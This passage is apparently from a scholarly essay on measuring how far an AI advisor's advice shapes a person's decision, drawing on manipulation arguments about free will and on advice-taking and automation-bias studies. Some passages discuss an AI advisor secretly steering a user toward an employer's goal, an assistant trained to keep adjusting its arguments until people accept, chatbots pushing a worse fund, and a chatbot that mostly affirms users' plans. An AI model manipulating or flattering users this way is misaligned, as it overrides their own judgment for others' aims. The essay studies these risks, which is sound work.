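Tierney and Glick object that the two conditions can favor different people. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday, and does so. The assassin's decision is more reliable, because she could have chosen another day or method and each choice would have predicted a different murder, while the boss chose only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more stable. An assassin acting on a whim might stay at home because of rain or a cold, whereas one with orders would probably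 go anyway, and if she failed, the boss could hire another. Deery and Nahmias give no way to weigh reliability against stability.

If neither the boss nor the assassin is the source, neither is responsible, although either would have been responsible if they had acted alone. It seems more natural to count both as sources, because each does better than the other on one condition. But Ernie ties with the goddess on reliability, so he would then count as a source of his theft too. That would remove the difference between him and Bernie, which the reply to Pereboom depends on.

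Ranking one condition above the other doesn't work either. If reliability comes first, the boss escapes blame because he had fewer ways to vary his order, and if stability comes first, the assassin escapes it. Tierney and Glick add the example of a crash caused by a pothole and a distracted driver. The pothole might predict the crash under more conditions than the driver's distraction does, which would make it the source and excuse the driver. Limiting the candidates to people doesn't help, because a careful truck driver nearby might also have a more stable relation to the crash than the distracted driver does.

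Deery and Nahmias hint at another option, that being a source could be a matter of degree. If each person's degree depends only on how invariant their own decision is, the boss and the assassin can both be responsible, perhaps to different extents. But Ernie's and Bernie's decisions are equally invariant, so they would be equally responsible, and the goddess would just be responsible as well.

A defender could instead include the boss's order in the assassin's psychology, as one of her reasons. Her decision would then be at least as stable as his and more reliable, so she alone would be the source. Tierney and Glick reply that this excuses the boss again. They also argue that using a theory of free will to choose what to include is circular, because the point was to learn from causation who acts freely. They conclude that invariance helps to identify the most effective intervention, such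 as filling the pothole, but doesn't settle whom to blame.

This objection weakens the theory of responsibility more than it weakens the proposed marker. Someone worried about an AI advisor may well want to know where to intervene, whether or not anyone is to blame. But the conflict between the conditions has to be settled before anyone can identify a dominant cause.

### Luck and causal deviance

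De Marco and Cyr raise a different problem, that of manipulators who succeed by luck. A novice neurosurgeon tries to turn Nelida, a kind woman, into a killer. The operation happens to work, and she shoots her neighbor. Most of his later patients die, and one ends up with an unrelated obsession. Almost any change in the circumstances would have spoiled Nelida's operation too, so her own decision has the stronger invariance relation to the killing and she is the source. Yet she seems no more responsible than the victim of an expert would be.

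In another pair of cases, Mac is driving with a machine that can rewrite people's values. A coffee cup falls on the machine's button and changes the values of Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus, and she kills her neighbor. If Mac had no plans for her, the source is Claudia. If he was already on his way to do this to her, his plan would have succeeded whether or not the cup fell, so the source is Mac, even though the same accident changed her in the same way. De Marco and Cyr find it strange that the verdicts differ.

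De Marco and Cyr compare such views with "bypassing" views, on which a person loses responsibility when something significantly changes their values without engaging their ability to assess them. These views give the same verdict on Nelida and Claudia however the change came about. But the bypassing views have trouble with Ernie, because nobody ever bypassed his abilities. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive result.

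Deery and Nahmias also cite experiments on how people judge such cases. In one hypothetical case used by Murray and Lombrozo, somebody drugs a businessman to make him desperately want to kill, and he kills someone. In the comparison case, a nut falls into a businessman's coffee, and he flips the table and kills the person opposite because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. De Marco and Cyr object that the cases differ both in whether there is a manipulator and in how much the man has changed, so either could explain a difference in people's judgments.

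Buckareff's soft-line reply concerns the route from intention to action. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. He does what he wanted to do, but not intentionally, because the causal route was deviant. A route can also be deviant because it passes through someone else's intentions. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and decides to produce the matching movements in him. Buckareff argues that Case 1 has this structure. Plum sets out to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists take over and make it up for him, so he doesn't decide.

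Pereboom stipulated that Plum's psychology keeps the regularities of genuine agency, and he notes that people can also become more selfish when they learn their home team has lost. Buckareff answers that a disappointed fan is responding to his surroundings, and nobody is guiding him to a chosen result. It still seems a strong claim that Plum makes no decision, since the neuroscientists only alter how he weighs his reasons. Buckareff limits the argument to direct manipulation and is unsure whether a soft-line reply is best for Cases 2 and 3. The argument would rarely apply to advice, since Dana reads what the assistant writes and thinks about it.

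### Dana's decision under the definition

Suppose Dana decides on Monday to accept the job and signs the contract on Tuesday, but would have refused if the assistant had rated the offer at 20 instead of 90. The rating of 90 was then decisive advice, but that doesn't make it the source of her action.

The table compares her actual assistant, which only gives its rating, with one that the employer secretly controls and has set up to get her to sign. The changes to her circumstances and values happen on Monday night.

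| What changes | The assistant only gives its rating | The employer controls the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The rating is 20 instead of 90 | She refuses | She refuses, but the employer would not allow a 20 |
| She loses her savings | She doesn't sign | The assistant finds her a relocation loan, and she signs |
| She comes to care most about living near her parents | She doesn't sign | The assistant points out that the salary will pay for flights home, and she signs |

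With the first assistant, the source is Dana. The rating affects the signing only through her decision, so anything that breaks the link between her decision and the signing also breaks the rating's link to the signing. The rating's influence is less stable than her decision's, because her friend could have talked her out of the job before she decided. It is also less reliable, because Dana can accept, refuse or ask for a later start, and her choice among these predicts the outcome much better than a number out of 100 does.

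With the second assistant, the employer's plan is more stable than Dana's decision because it survives the loss of her savings and her change of heart. But her decision is more reliable than the plan, because the employer settles only that she will sign, while Dana chooses the start date and negotiates the terms. As in the case of the boss and the assassin, the definition therefore doesn't determine which is the source of the action. The goddess example avoids this problem only because she can fix every detail, which no real manipulator can do.

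Even when the definition gives an answer, it ranks the causes rather than giving each a percentage. Suppose an investigator lists ten things that could happen before Tuesday. Dana would sign because of the employer's plan in nine of them, and because of her own decision in six of those nine. The plan is the more stable cause, but 90% and 60% can't be shares of one decision because they add up to 150%.

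Dividing each number by their total would give the employer 60% and Dana 40%. But the investigator could just as well have listed the loss of her savings as five separate losses of different sizes. If the plan survives all five and Dana's decision survives none, the counts become thirteen and six, and the shares 68% and 32%. The ranking stays the same only because the plan survives every change that Dana's decision does. If each survived some changes that the other did not, the ranking could also depend on how the investigator drew up the list.

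Tierney and Glick consider requiring degrees of sourcehood to add up to 1, so that the goddess's large share would reduce Ernie's. They reject this because several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together, and because experiments suggest that ordinary judgments of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total. Under this requirement, any additional cause, however minor, would also reduce Ernie's share. Torek likewise objects to speaking of "the" source, and argues that when people act together toward a goal, responsibility usually multiplies.

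### An advisor with no aim for her

The goddess knows what each possible design would lead to, can carry out any of them, and intends a particular result. A real advisor would know far less. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that nobody in a universe like ours could have her knowledge, even if determinism is true. They imagine a chain of 5,000 dominoes, timed so that the last one hits a switch and lights a sign after 500 seconds. Just as the first domino falls, a flare leaves the sun, and its radiation disables the switch before the last domino reaches it. No information travels faster than light, so no one could have known about the flare when the chain started.

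This may show that no real manipulator could guarantee an action decades ahead. But it does little to rule out ordinary manipulation because, as De Marco and Cyr reply, people control one another without perfect prediction. The employer in the table only needs to respond to Dana's likely objections.

The definition doesn't require an intention either, since an intervention need not involve human action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In practice, though, an influence is unlikely to keep producing the same decision through many changes unless something corrects for them. An intention can do this, but other things may be able to as well. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe, whose work De Marco and Cyr discuss, thinks what matters is whether a manipulator tracks how the victim responds to reasons, and he allows that something without intentions could do so. An assistant trained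 to maximize accepted offers might learn to change its arguments until people accepted. It could then have a highly stable influence on Dana's decision even if it had no intentions and its makers had never thought about her.

An assistant that instead tries to help Dana carry out her own plans changes its advice when her plans change, so it doesn't hold her to any one outcome. Buckareff compares a brain implant that restores a damaged ability to decide, and so works as part of the person, with a device that carries out its designer's intentions. If the employer controls the assistant, the employer is therefore the candidate for the source of her action, and a measure that credited everything to the assistant would pick out the wrong party.

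Under this account, the friend who would have argued for the job if the assistant hadn't is not the source. Deery and Nahmias hold that someone who stands ready to intervene but never does isn't an actual cause, and so can't be the source. De Marco and Cyr question this, because the decision to ensure an outcome can be stably related to that outcome even if nobody has to act on the decision.

Torek points out that the goddess's control doesn't depend on the details of Ernie's deliberation. If he had found one argument unconvincing, she could have got the same result through another. This may be the most useful feature of her control for judging an advisor. An investigator could therefore ask whether Dana would still have accepted the job if her reasons had been different. The investigator can't tell from her one actual decision, since she hears the same 90 and accepts with either assistant.

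## How far people move their estimates towards advice

Psychologists usually study the influence of advice on many small judgments instead of one large decision. In a judge-advisor experiment, the "judge" is just the person who decides. She writes down a first estimate, such as the distance between two cities, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. Some experimenters pay her for accuracy. The weight of advice is how far she moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between it and her first estimate:

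weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Dana started at 40, heard a 90 and ended at 80, so her weight of advice is

(80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8.

If she would give the same weight to any rating, a 20 would have taken her to 40 + 0.8 × (20 − 40) = 24, which is 56 points lower than where she ended. The weight of advice then measures how much her readiness would change if the advice changed, which was the first reading of "share". The assumption may be wrong, since people may give less weight to advice far from their own view.

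In a laboratory, little besides the advice comes between the two estimates, but Dana's weight of 0.8 also includes her friend's influence. If the friend had rated the job at 85, the same formula would give the friend a weight of 40/45, or about 0.89. The two weights would then add up to 1.69, which is more than the 1 that would account for the whole decision.

### Why psychologists say people underweight advice

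In 1997, Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer trained people to make a judgment from several cues and then offered them advice. People typically moved their estimates only about 20 to 30% of the way towards the advice. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found a similar reluctance in 2000 when they asked people for the dates of historical events, and the tendency became known as egocentric discounting. Yaniv attributes it to people knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. If that is right, people might discount a chatbot's advice less, because it can give reasons at length.

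*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. No other feature of the participants or the task independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. Bailey and colleagues finished collecting studies in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so these averages may not hold for chatbots.

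More recent work still suggests that people underuse advice. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, calls egocentric discounting one of the field's most consistent findings and uses research on it to explore why clinicians often prefer their own judgment to statistical algorithms. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a study in which people used good advice less than they could have.

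Calling this underweighting assumes a right amount, which statistics can supply in simple cases. Suppose the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, their errors are unrelated, and the variance of each one's errors is 1. If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of her final error is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*².

This is lowest at *w* = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. At *w* = 0.3 it is 0.58, so a judge who always moves 30% of the way still gets most of the benefit. If the advisor's errors are typically half the size of the judge's, the best weight rises to 0.8, which is also Dana's figure. A high weight can therefore be the most accurate one. Nobody could check this for Dana, though, because her readiness to move to another city has no correct value.

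### What an average weight hides

Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that people seldom move their estimates about 30% of the way towards advice, though that is the typical average shift. People often kept their first estimate, sometimes chose a value in between, and sometimes adopted the advice completely.

Advice can therefore affect two judges with the same average weight very differently. Suppose one moves 30% of the way towards the advice on every question, while the other ignores it on seven questions out of ten and adopts it completely on the other three. Both have an average weight of 0.3. But the second judge gains no accuracy if her advisor is only as good as she is, because she never combines their estimates in a way that lets their errors cancel. The advisor also fully determines three of her answers. If those three concerned her health, her job and her marriage, an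 average of 0.3 would greatly understate the advisor's influence on her life.

In *Do humans trust advice more if it comes from ai?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2022) proposed a model in which a person first decides whether to use advice, and then how far to move towards it. They found that people's beliefs about how well AI performs affected their trust in its advice, but that once people accepted the advice, they treated it much like a peer's. A measure of dominance would be more useful if it reported the two steps separately, because rarely consulting an advisor but always following its advice is different from being slightly affected by every suggestion.

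### Telling people that an algorithm gave the advice

For some years, many researchers expected AI to have less influence than people. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms a human.

In judge-advisor experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice. They moved 45% of the way towards it on average if they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they believed it came from other people. Researchers who were asked to predict this kind of result expected the opposite. The effect weakened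 when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two preregistered studies that tried to produce algorithm aversion by showing participants that the algorithm was good but not perfect. The attempt failed, and participants discounted identical advice less when they believed that an algorithm had at least partly generated it.

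Syntheses of this research don't all agree, however. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect".

Since only the label differs, these experiments come close to a clean intervention on people's beliefs about the source, but they don't vary the advice itself. They show whether an AI would have more influence than a person who gave the same advice, but not whether the AI's influence is large or small.

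### Investments and donations in 2026

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, compared people's stated preferences with their behaviour in three experiments with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes the experiments, which were published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Participants said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount. Their choices affected how much real money they won or lost.

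Participants moved their estimates about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In one experiment, people with less trust in AI were more likely to prefer a human advisor but were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations. General distrust of AI may therefore do little to limit the influence of a particular piece of AI advice.

But the preference was fairly mild in earlier results. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, presents two of the pair's experiments, one with 138 people investing over 32 rounds and one with 578 people over 26. In the first, the average preference was 56.78 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. The average weight of advice was 0.43. People with strong preferences took more advice from the source they preferred, and the second experiment replicated these results. Someone who strongly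 dislikes AI may therefore resist its advice more than the average suggests.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied advice given in a live conversation rather than as a single number. Participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The study randomly assigned them to discuss the decision first with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it first with another participant, or to decide without advice. Those advised by the AI rated the advice as much more convincing than those advised by a person did (5.01 against 3.45), and rated their advisor as more rational and trustworthy.

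The average donation was £25.8 after an AI conversation, £28.3 after a human one and £30.4 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence that the AI had no effect. The 95% interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice, calculated from the reported figures, runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more, and £10 is a third of the average donation without advice. The average can also stay the same when people move in opposite directions. Five participants in the two advice groups changed their donation by more than £50, one upwards and four downwards.

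In a third experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30, a difference of roughly 50 points between the two. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not reduce its influence. Human advisors with a financial incentive to promote a fund also influenced people's choices, but significantly less.

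### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that the chatbots had different instructions. Greubel and colleagues had theirs promote a particular fund. Maier and colleagues only told theirs to give advice about the donation and stay on topic. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never challenged a plan outright.

Maier and colleagues also asked the same model to make the donation decision itself, outside any conversation with a participant. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.9. The model apparently adapted its suggestions to the people it was talking to. An advisor that does this can do little to change anyone's decision, however persuasive it might be when pursuing an aim of its own.

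The tasks also differed. A person can be mistaken about which of two funds is better, and an advisor can correct or exploit that mistake. There is no objectively correct amount to give to charity, so people may have less reason to defer. This explanation is tentative, because Bailey and colleagues compared tasks with and without a definite answer and found that the kind of task did not independently predict how much weight people gave to advice.

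The results of Musso and Kappes are also compatible with those of Maier and colleagues. Musso and Kappes measured how far each person moved towards a recommendation, while Maier and colleagues compared the average donations of groups. If an advisor tells half of its users to give more and the other half to give less, everyone could follow the advice without changing the average donation.

### What the measure needs

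Weight of advice requires a first estimate, a numerical scale and a numerical recommendation. Everyday decisions often lack all three. In the donation experiment, the decision was itself a number, but the advisor named an amount in only 142 of 294 conversations, so weight of advice cannot be calculated for the other 152.

People may also become reluctant to abandon a first estimate once they have recorded it. Maier and colleagues asked for an initial preference only in the two groups that received advice. The group without advice therefore differed from the others in two ways, and stating a preference could have partly offset an effect of the conversation.

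When the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, whether or not the person then changes their estimate. Experimenters can discard such cases in a laboratory, but chatbots often agree with their users, and agreement can affect a decision. If Dana had started at 90 with serious doubts, and the assistant's rating of 90 had stopped her from looking into them, the advice might have determined her decision without changing her rating.

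When an AI adapts its advice to the user, the "advice" could mean either what it suggested or what it would have chosen itself. Suppose a participant plans to give £30, the AI suggests £37, and she gives £35. Her weight of advice is 5/7, or 0.71. If the model would have chosen £97 itself, using that amount as the advice gives a weight of 5/67, or 0.07. The first figure measures how closely she followed the AI's suggestion, and the second measures how far she moved towards the AI's own choice. Someone worried that an AI is imposing its own preferences would want the second figure, but a transcript contains only the numbers needed to calculate the first.

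A high weight also doesn't make the advice decisive. Suppose Dana will accept the job if her readiness reaches 60. The table shows her final rating for different first ratings and weights.

| First rating | Weight of advice | If the assistant says 90 | If the assistant says 20 | Is the advice decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 80, accepts | 24, refuses | Yes |
| 40 | 0.3 | 55, refuses | 34, refuses | No |
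| 70 | 0.3 | 76, accepts | 55, refuses | Yes |

If she gives the assistant's advice a weight of 0.3, it determines her choice when she starts at 70 but not when she starts at 40. To know whether the advice was decisive, an investigator would also need to know how close she was to changing her mind, which experiments that collect only estimates don't record.

### Influence before and after the estimate

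The formula counts the first estimate as entirely the person's own. But if the assistant had already chosen which three vacancies Dana saw, or had described the move as a chance to "finally put your career first", it would also have influenced her first estimate of 40, and her score of 0.8 would not include that influence.

This problem could get worse over time. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) tested whether advice improves the first estimates people make on later questions. They note that researchers had concentrated on how advice changes a person's answer to the same question. Suppose Dana learns from the assistant how to judge a salary and rates her next offer at 85 before asking about it. The assistant says 90, and she settles on 87. Her weight of advice is now 2/5, or 0.4, half what it was before, although the assistant's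 way of judging jobs now affects her before she asks. If she came to rate every job exactly as the assistant does, her weight of advice could not be measured.

Advice can also affect people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment on computer recommendations that contradict a person's judgment. Participants were less confident when they believed the advice came from AI, and confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice. Someone who keeps her first estimate has a weight of advice of 0, but she may trust her own judgment less afterwards. Participants chose whether to reject the advice, so rejecting it may not have caused the larger fall. For theories of autonomy that require self-trust, though, a loss of confidence could matter more than a small change in an estimate.

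The most serious weakness of the proposed marker is that the weight of advice can't distinguish learning from deference. In the traditional experiments, the judge sees only a number, without reasons, so if she moves towards it, she must be relying at least partly on the advisor. In a conversation, the advisor also gives reasons. If an assistant advises 90, two people who move from 40 to 80 both score 0.8, even if one moved because the assistant pointed out a pension she had overlooked and the other because she assumes that it knows best.

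Changing the label on advice while keeping the content the same can help separate the influence of its apparent source from the influence of its reasons. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that involving a human in an AI-based service helped largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing. This influence comes from who seems to stand behind the advice, not from the reasons for it. But even a strong response to a label could be sensible if the label is a good guide to quality. A further test is to make some of the advice wrong, because a person weighing the reasons should follow the wrong advice less often.

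## Reliance on automated aids that are sometimes wrong

Researchers who study pilots and doctors have tested people with wrong advice since the early 1990s. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid, even when other available evidence contradicts it. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong prompt. Dana would make one if her assistant misstated the salary and she relied on its figure without opening the offer letter. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the aid didn't prompt them. Dana would make one if the letter offered only a one-year contract and she missed this because the assistant hadn't mentioned it.

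*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment from 1992, in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the wrong engine. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Some pilots would therefore probably have made it anyway, and the automation may account for only about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

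Mosier's group found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, so experience does not reliably protect against such errors. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick argued in 2000 that people use an aid more to save the effort of looking for information than because they think computers know best. Other researchers put more weight on excessive trust.

Jovchevski and colleagues think each explanation is right for different cases. In weak automation bias, a person follows the aid without looking at the evidence against it. In strong automation bias, she has seen that evidence and follows the aid anyway, so they count the strong kind as a form of deference. Their main example is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue images. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts gave up their own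 assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with an error in 38.

Jovchevski and colleagues count trust in an AI as excessive if it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, even when an expert might seem reasonable to trust it because she is unsure of her own estimate. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI's data underrepresents people with irregular incomes, and who still follows it when it rejects such an applicant. The officer does seem biased, because he knows about the weakness, but someone who had no way of knowing about it could trust the system too much without reasoning badly.

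### Measuring reliance with one table

Most measures of reliance compare a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. Suppose some doctors judge whether each of 200 X-rays shows a fracture. For each X-ray, they record an answer, see an AI aid's answer, and answer again. The invented counts below cover every combination of right and wrong answers.

| Own answer | Advice | Final answer | Number of decisions |
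|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Right | Right | Right | 98 |

The doctors are right 120 times on their own and 155 times with the aid. The aid itself is right 160 times. The same counts give the following measures.

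| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice, out of all decisions | 171/200 = 85.5% |
| Switch rate | Changes to match the advice, out of all first answers that differed from it | 57/80 = 71% |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice followed, out of all wrong advice | 28/40 = 70% |
| Underreliance | Right advice rejected, out of all right advice | 17/160 = 11% |
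| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected, out of those that met right advice | 45/60 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept, out of those that met wrong advice | 8/20 = 40% |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how misjudging one's own competence affects reliance on AI, uses the agreement and switch rates along with the two relative measures. Agreement is the least informative of these because in 114 of the 171 matches, the doctor had given the same answer before seeing the advice. The switch rate leaves those cases out, but it doesn't distinguish the 45 changes that corrected a mistake from the 12 that introduced one.

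Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed the relative measures in 2023 to separate these changes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain that such measures need a first answer, because without one a researcher can't tell whether the aid misled a doctor or she would have made the same mistake unaided. The 70% overreliance figure mixes the two, since in 16 of the 28 cases the doctor was wrong from the start.

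Casolin and colleagues also set out the measures from *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, a 2023 paper by Federico Cabitza and colleagues. "Technology dominance" is the influence that a technology exerts over its users' decisions, and it can help or harm them. Cabitza's measure of harm, also called automation bias, divides the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping the right answer. Both odds are calculated over all 200 decisions:

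automation bias = (12/188) × (192/8) = 1.53

A result above 1 means that wrong advice more often displaced right answers than failed to. The matching measure for right advice, "detrimental algorithmic aversion", compares the mistakes people kept with those they corrected:

detrimental algorithmic aversion = (15/185) × (155/45) = 0.28

A result below 1 means that the doctors accepted most of the corrections. These measures add little to the relative ones. The first is close to the ratio of 12 to 8, which follows from a relative self-reliance of 40%. Neither measures the share of a decision that came from the aid, despite the word "dominance".

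Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, surveyed 22 experiments and found no agreed set of measures. Thirteen reported overreliance, ten reported relative AI reliance, nine reported relative self-reliance, and only two took the dominance approach. Measures with the same name can also differ. For example, the survey's formula for overreliance divides the number of right answers changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. For the doctors, this gives 12/80, or 15%, instead of 70%.

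The experiments also provide little evidence about professionals or long-term use. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI, and most studied one-off interactions.

### Changes that the advice didn't cause

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) applied Cabitza's measures to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. The participants classified 21 images of eardrums as normal or as showing one of two conditions. They then saw the same images with suggestions attributed to a fictitious AI. The suggestions were right for 18 images and wrong for three.

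Automation bias was 1.2 overall, and 0.9 among doctors with at least eleven years' experience. On the three images with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. In 322 cases, participants answered correctly before seeing the wrong advice, but their final answer was wrong in 174 of them.

Some of the 174 changes would probably have happened without the AI's wrong advice. In 3,132 cases the first answer was right and the AI agreed with it, yet participants changed to a wrong answer in 284 of them (9%). The advice can hardly have persuaded them to do that. People are inconsistent when they judge the same image twice, and no comparison group saw the images a second time without the AI. Inconsistency alone might have changed more than 9% of right answers on the images with wrong advice, because those images were harder.

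A person's first answer is therefore an imperfect guide to what they would have decided without advice. Dana's readiness might have changed overnight even if she had talked to nobody.

### When advice replaces "I don't know"

The table of right and wrong answers leaves out people who decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this response, with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, and randomly assigned whether participants had access to its answers.

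In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. When no money was at stake, participants declined 35% of the questions without the advice and 1% with it.

Across the pooled groups that had no financial incentives, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Because accuracy fell, the AI must have led some people to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have given right ones, rather than only filling gaps in their knowledge. One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 with the AI.

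Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose AI system usually answers factual questions correctly could reasonably expect it to know the color of a uniform. The rise in confidence would then be a mistake about this particular system, not necessarily a failure to think. No one has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

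Money changed people's behavior somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, this incentive raised accuracy among those with AI access from 11% to 16%, and they consulted the AI about 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. The incentive made no significant difference to accuracy among participants without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access affects people's willingness to use their own judgment, rather than their ability to do so. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, which would also have raised their accuracy.

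The sharp drop in "I don't know" answers matters for Dana because she could have put off her decision. If she would otherwise have asked the employer for another week, the assistant may have influenced her by making her feel ready to decide. A measure that starts from her first rating of 40 would miss this influence.

### Wrong scores with a human or an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals are less willing to correct an AI than a person. According to the online publication Silicon Canals, the participants were 1,339 teachers in Greece, and in one version of the task, work that deserved eight points had received five. The teachers had everything they needed to work out the right score.

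All the teachers reviewed the same work. The researchers randomly varied whether the wrong score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. They then measured how far each teacher's revised score was from the objective one. For harsh scores, this error was 22% larger with the AI label than with the human label. For lenient scores, the label made no detectable difference.

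If teachers left an average error of 1 point under the human label, a 22% increase would mean they left 1.22 points under the AI label. The AI label would then account for 0.22 of the 1.22 points, or about 18% of the error rather than 22%. The other 82% would have remained if the score had come from a colleague. Most of the failure to correct harsh scores may come from a general reluctance to change a mark that is already on the page.

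Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to the ability and responsibility that teachers saw in the algorithm when it was harsh. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomized the labels but not the teachers' beliefs. Still, the difference between harsh and lenient scores suggests that one overall figure for an advisor's influence could mislead, because the same teachers might defer to the advisor on one kind of error and not on another.

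### Obeying a reliable aid

All these experiments count following good advice as a success. Someone who always followed the X-ray aid would be right in 160 of the 200 cases, five more than the doctors who sometimes overruled it. That person would have zero underreliance and 100% relative AI reliance. Raees and Papangelis similarly say that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may perform well while merely complying with it.

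Her relative self-reliance would be zero, which would reveal her dependence on the aid, but only if the aid made enough mistakes. An aid that is right 99% of the time would make about two errors in 200 cases, and a doctor who is right 60% of the time would typically have the right answer in only one of them. One case is too few to judge how much she relies on the aid. If the aid made no errors, relative self-reliance would be zero divided by zero. The measure therefore becomes less useful as the advisor improves and people have more reason to stop checking.

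An average score can also rise because people become more compliant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). According to the paper, the result isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

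A defender of these measures can reply that if people follow right advice more often than wrong advice, that is evidence they are still using their own judgment. This sensitivity to errors is easy to calculate from the cases where a person initially disagreed with the advice. In those cases, the doctors followed the advice 75% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 15 percentage points. The difference would be zero for someone who always followed the advice or never did.

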